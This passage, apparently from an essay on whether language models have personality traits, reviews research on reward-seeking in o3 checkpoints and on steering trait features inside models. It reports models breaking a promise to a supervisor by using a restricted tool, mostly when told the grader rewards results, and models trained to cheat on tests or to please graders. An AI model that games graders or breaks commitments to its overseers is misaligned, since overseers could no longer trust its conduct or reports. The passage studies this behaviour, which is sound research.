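The average grader gap across 14 coding evaluations tended to rise during o3's training, more strongly on some evaluations than on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law. In one honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then cannot finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

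| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A single tendency, to do what earns reward, may lead the late checkpoint to keep a promise when the grader rewards honesty and break it when the grader rewards results. Allport's definition allows for this, since he thought a trait could make different situations equivalent for the person who has it. The late checkpoint may therefore be more consistent than the early one in this trait, though someone who measured only honesty would miss the trait and call the checkpoint very inconsistent.

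The experiment also shows how awkward it can be to choose a boundary. Højmark and colleagues treat the two copies as the same model with different beliefs about its circumstances. Those beliefs are comparable to the one Darley and Batson gave some seminarians by telling them they were late. But Højmark and colleagues created the beliefs by changing the weights, so anyone who takes the weights to be the person would have to say that the experiment compared two people.

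To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The team's companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched its makers' impression that it had taken up cheating less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please.

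These checks are good evidence that the method detects a tendency to follow the grader. It is less certain that this tendency grows during training, because the checkpoints all come from one run of one model, and OpenAI had not yet given them the safety training that a released model receives. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One possible explanation, based on Van der Weij's prediction, is that o3's training was more varied, but the two models differ in many other ways. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, not as a global trait. For example, a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

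### Trait features inside a model

Allport could only infer traits from what people did, but researchers can look inside a model. As it processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a particular combination of these numbers, and researchers can check whether activity along it is associated with a trait. They can also "steer" the model by adding some of that combination to its activations while it runs.

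Frising and Balcells looked for directions in Llama 3.3 70B's activations that correspond to the Big Five traits. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano from *The Sopranos* and Logan Roy from *Succession*. They then gave it the characters' self-descriptions along with ordinary questions, recorded its activations, and calculated the direction that best predicted each trait score. These directions also separated adjectives for the high end of a trait from adjectives for the low end, so the directions captured more than the questionnaire's wording.

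The directions were less effective for steering. When the model had to pick the five of ten statements that best described it, adding more of the extraversion direction shifted its choices from "I don't talk a lot" towards "I am the life of the party". In open-ended writing, steering had limited effect, and a character description in the prompt could easily override it. Steering too strongly turned the answers into gibberish.

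Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. For each Big Five trait, they collected 500 pairs of reactions, with each pair showing both ends of the trait in the same situation. In a model with eight billion weights, the feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the 500 careless ones. After they reworded the reactions, the counts were 349 and 20. The neuroticism feature depended more on wording, and rewording reduced the difference between its two counts from 274 to 151.

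Zhang and colleagues kept a feature if steering with it worked on at least one question, which is a lenient standard. But they then tested the chosen features on separate situations in which a user asks for advice. Turning a feature up or down moved the advice towards the corresponding end of the trait, and the answers stayed coherent. The same changes made the model better at some social tasks and worse at others, in patterns the researchers consider consistent with findings about people.

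They call such a feature the "Person", which puts the boundary between person and situation deeper inside the agent than the weights, the persona or the whole system. This is hard to accept, because a feature isn't a tendency of a model just because researchers can turn it up or down. Alcohol makes many people more talkative, but it usually isn't the reason someone is talkative at breakfast. Similarly, steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but not that it does so when nobody intervenes.

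Llama has a direction for agreeableness partly because it can rate how agreeable characters such as Tony Soprano are, much as a novelist needs an idea of cruelty to write a cruel character. The direction persists in the weights, but it serves Llama's kindest personas as well as its cruellest. If a trait has a basis here, it is more likely to be the usual level of activation along the direction than the direction itself. A character description easily overrode steering, which suggests that the prompt strongly influences that level.

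A trait may not depend on a single feature either. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for "persona neurons" among the small units that make up the layers of two models with about eight billion weights each. They asked the models questions on 30 topics under opposite personality instructions, and selected the neurons that were active more often under one instruction than the other, by more than 10 percentage points. Within one trait, the patterns for the most dissimilar topics differed about as much as the patterns for different traits. Similar topics had similar patterns, so the variation was not random.

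Wei and colleagues compare this to the if–then profiles that Mischel and Shoda described in people. The resemblance is suggestive, but their maps are based on how often each neuron was active, so some of the distance between topics may reflect subject matter instead of personality. Taking the situation into account improved steering only slightly. Their method scored 9.26 out of 10 for expressing the intended personality on new questions, compared with 9.09 for an earlier method of adjusting neurons.

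Better evidence for a lasting basis would come from models that nobody had told to play a character. Researchers could measure a feature's ordinary activity across many situations, check whether it predicts what the model does in new ones, and then suppress it to see whether the behaviour disappears. Anthropic did something like the last step when it suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment altered activity already present in the model rather than adding a character from outside, though evaluation awareness is not a personality trait.

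Comparing models by their internal features would be harder. Zhang and colleagues' extraversion feature is number 27,392 in layer 13 of one model, and an unrelated model need not have a matching feature. Versions trained from the same starting weights are easier to compare, because a direction found in one may keep its meaning in the next. Researchers could then test whether the version with more activity along an honesty direction also lies less, which they cannot learn by steering a single model.
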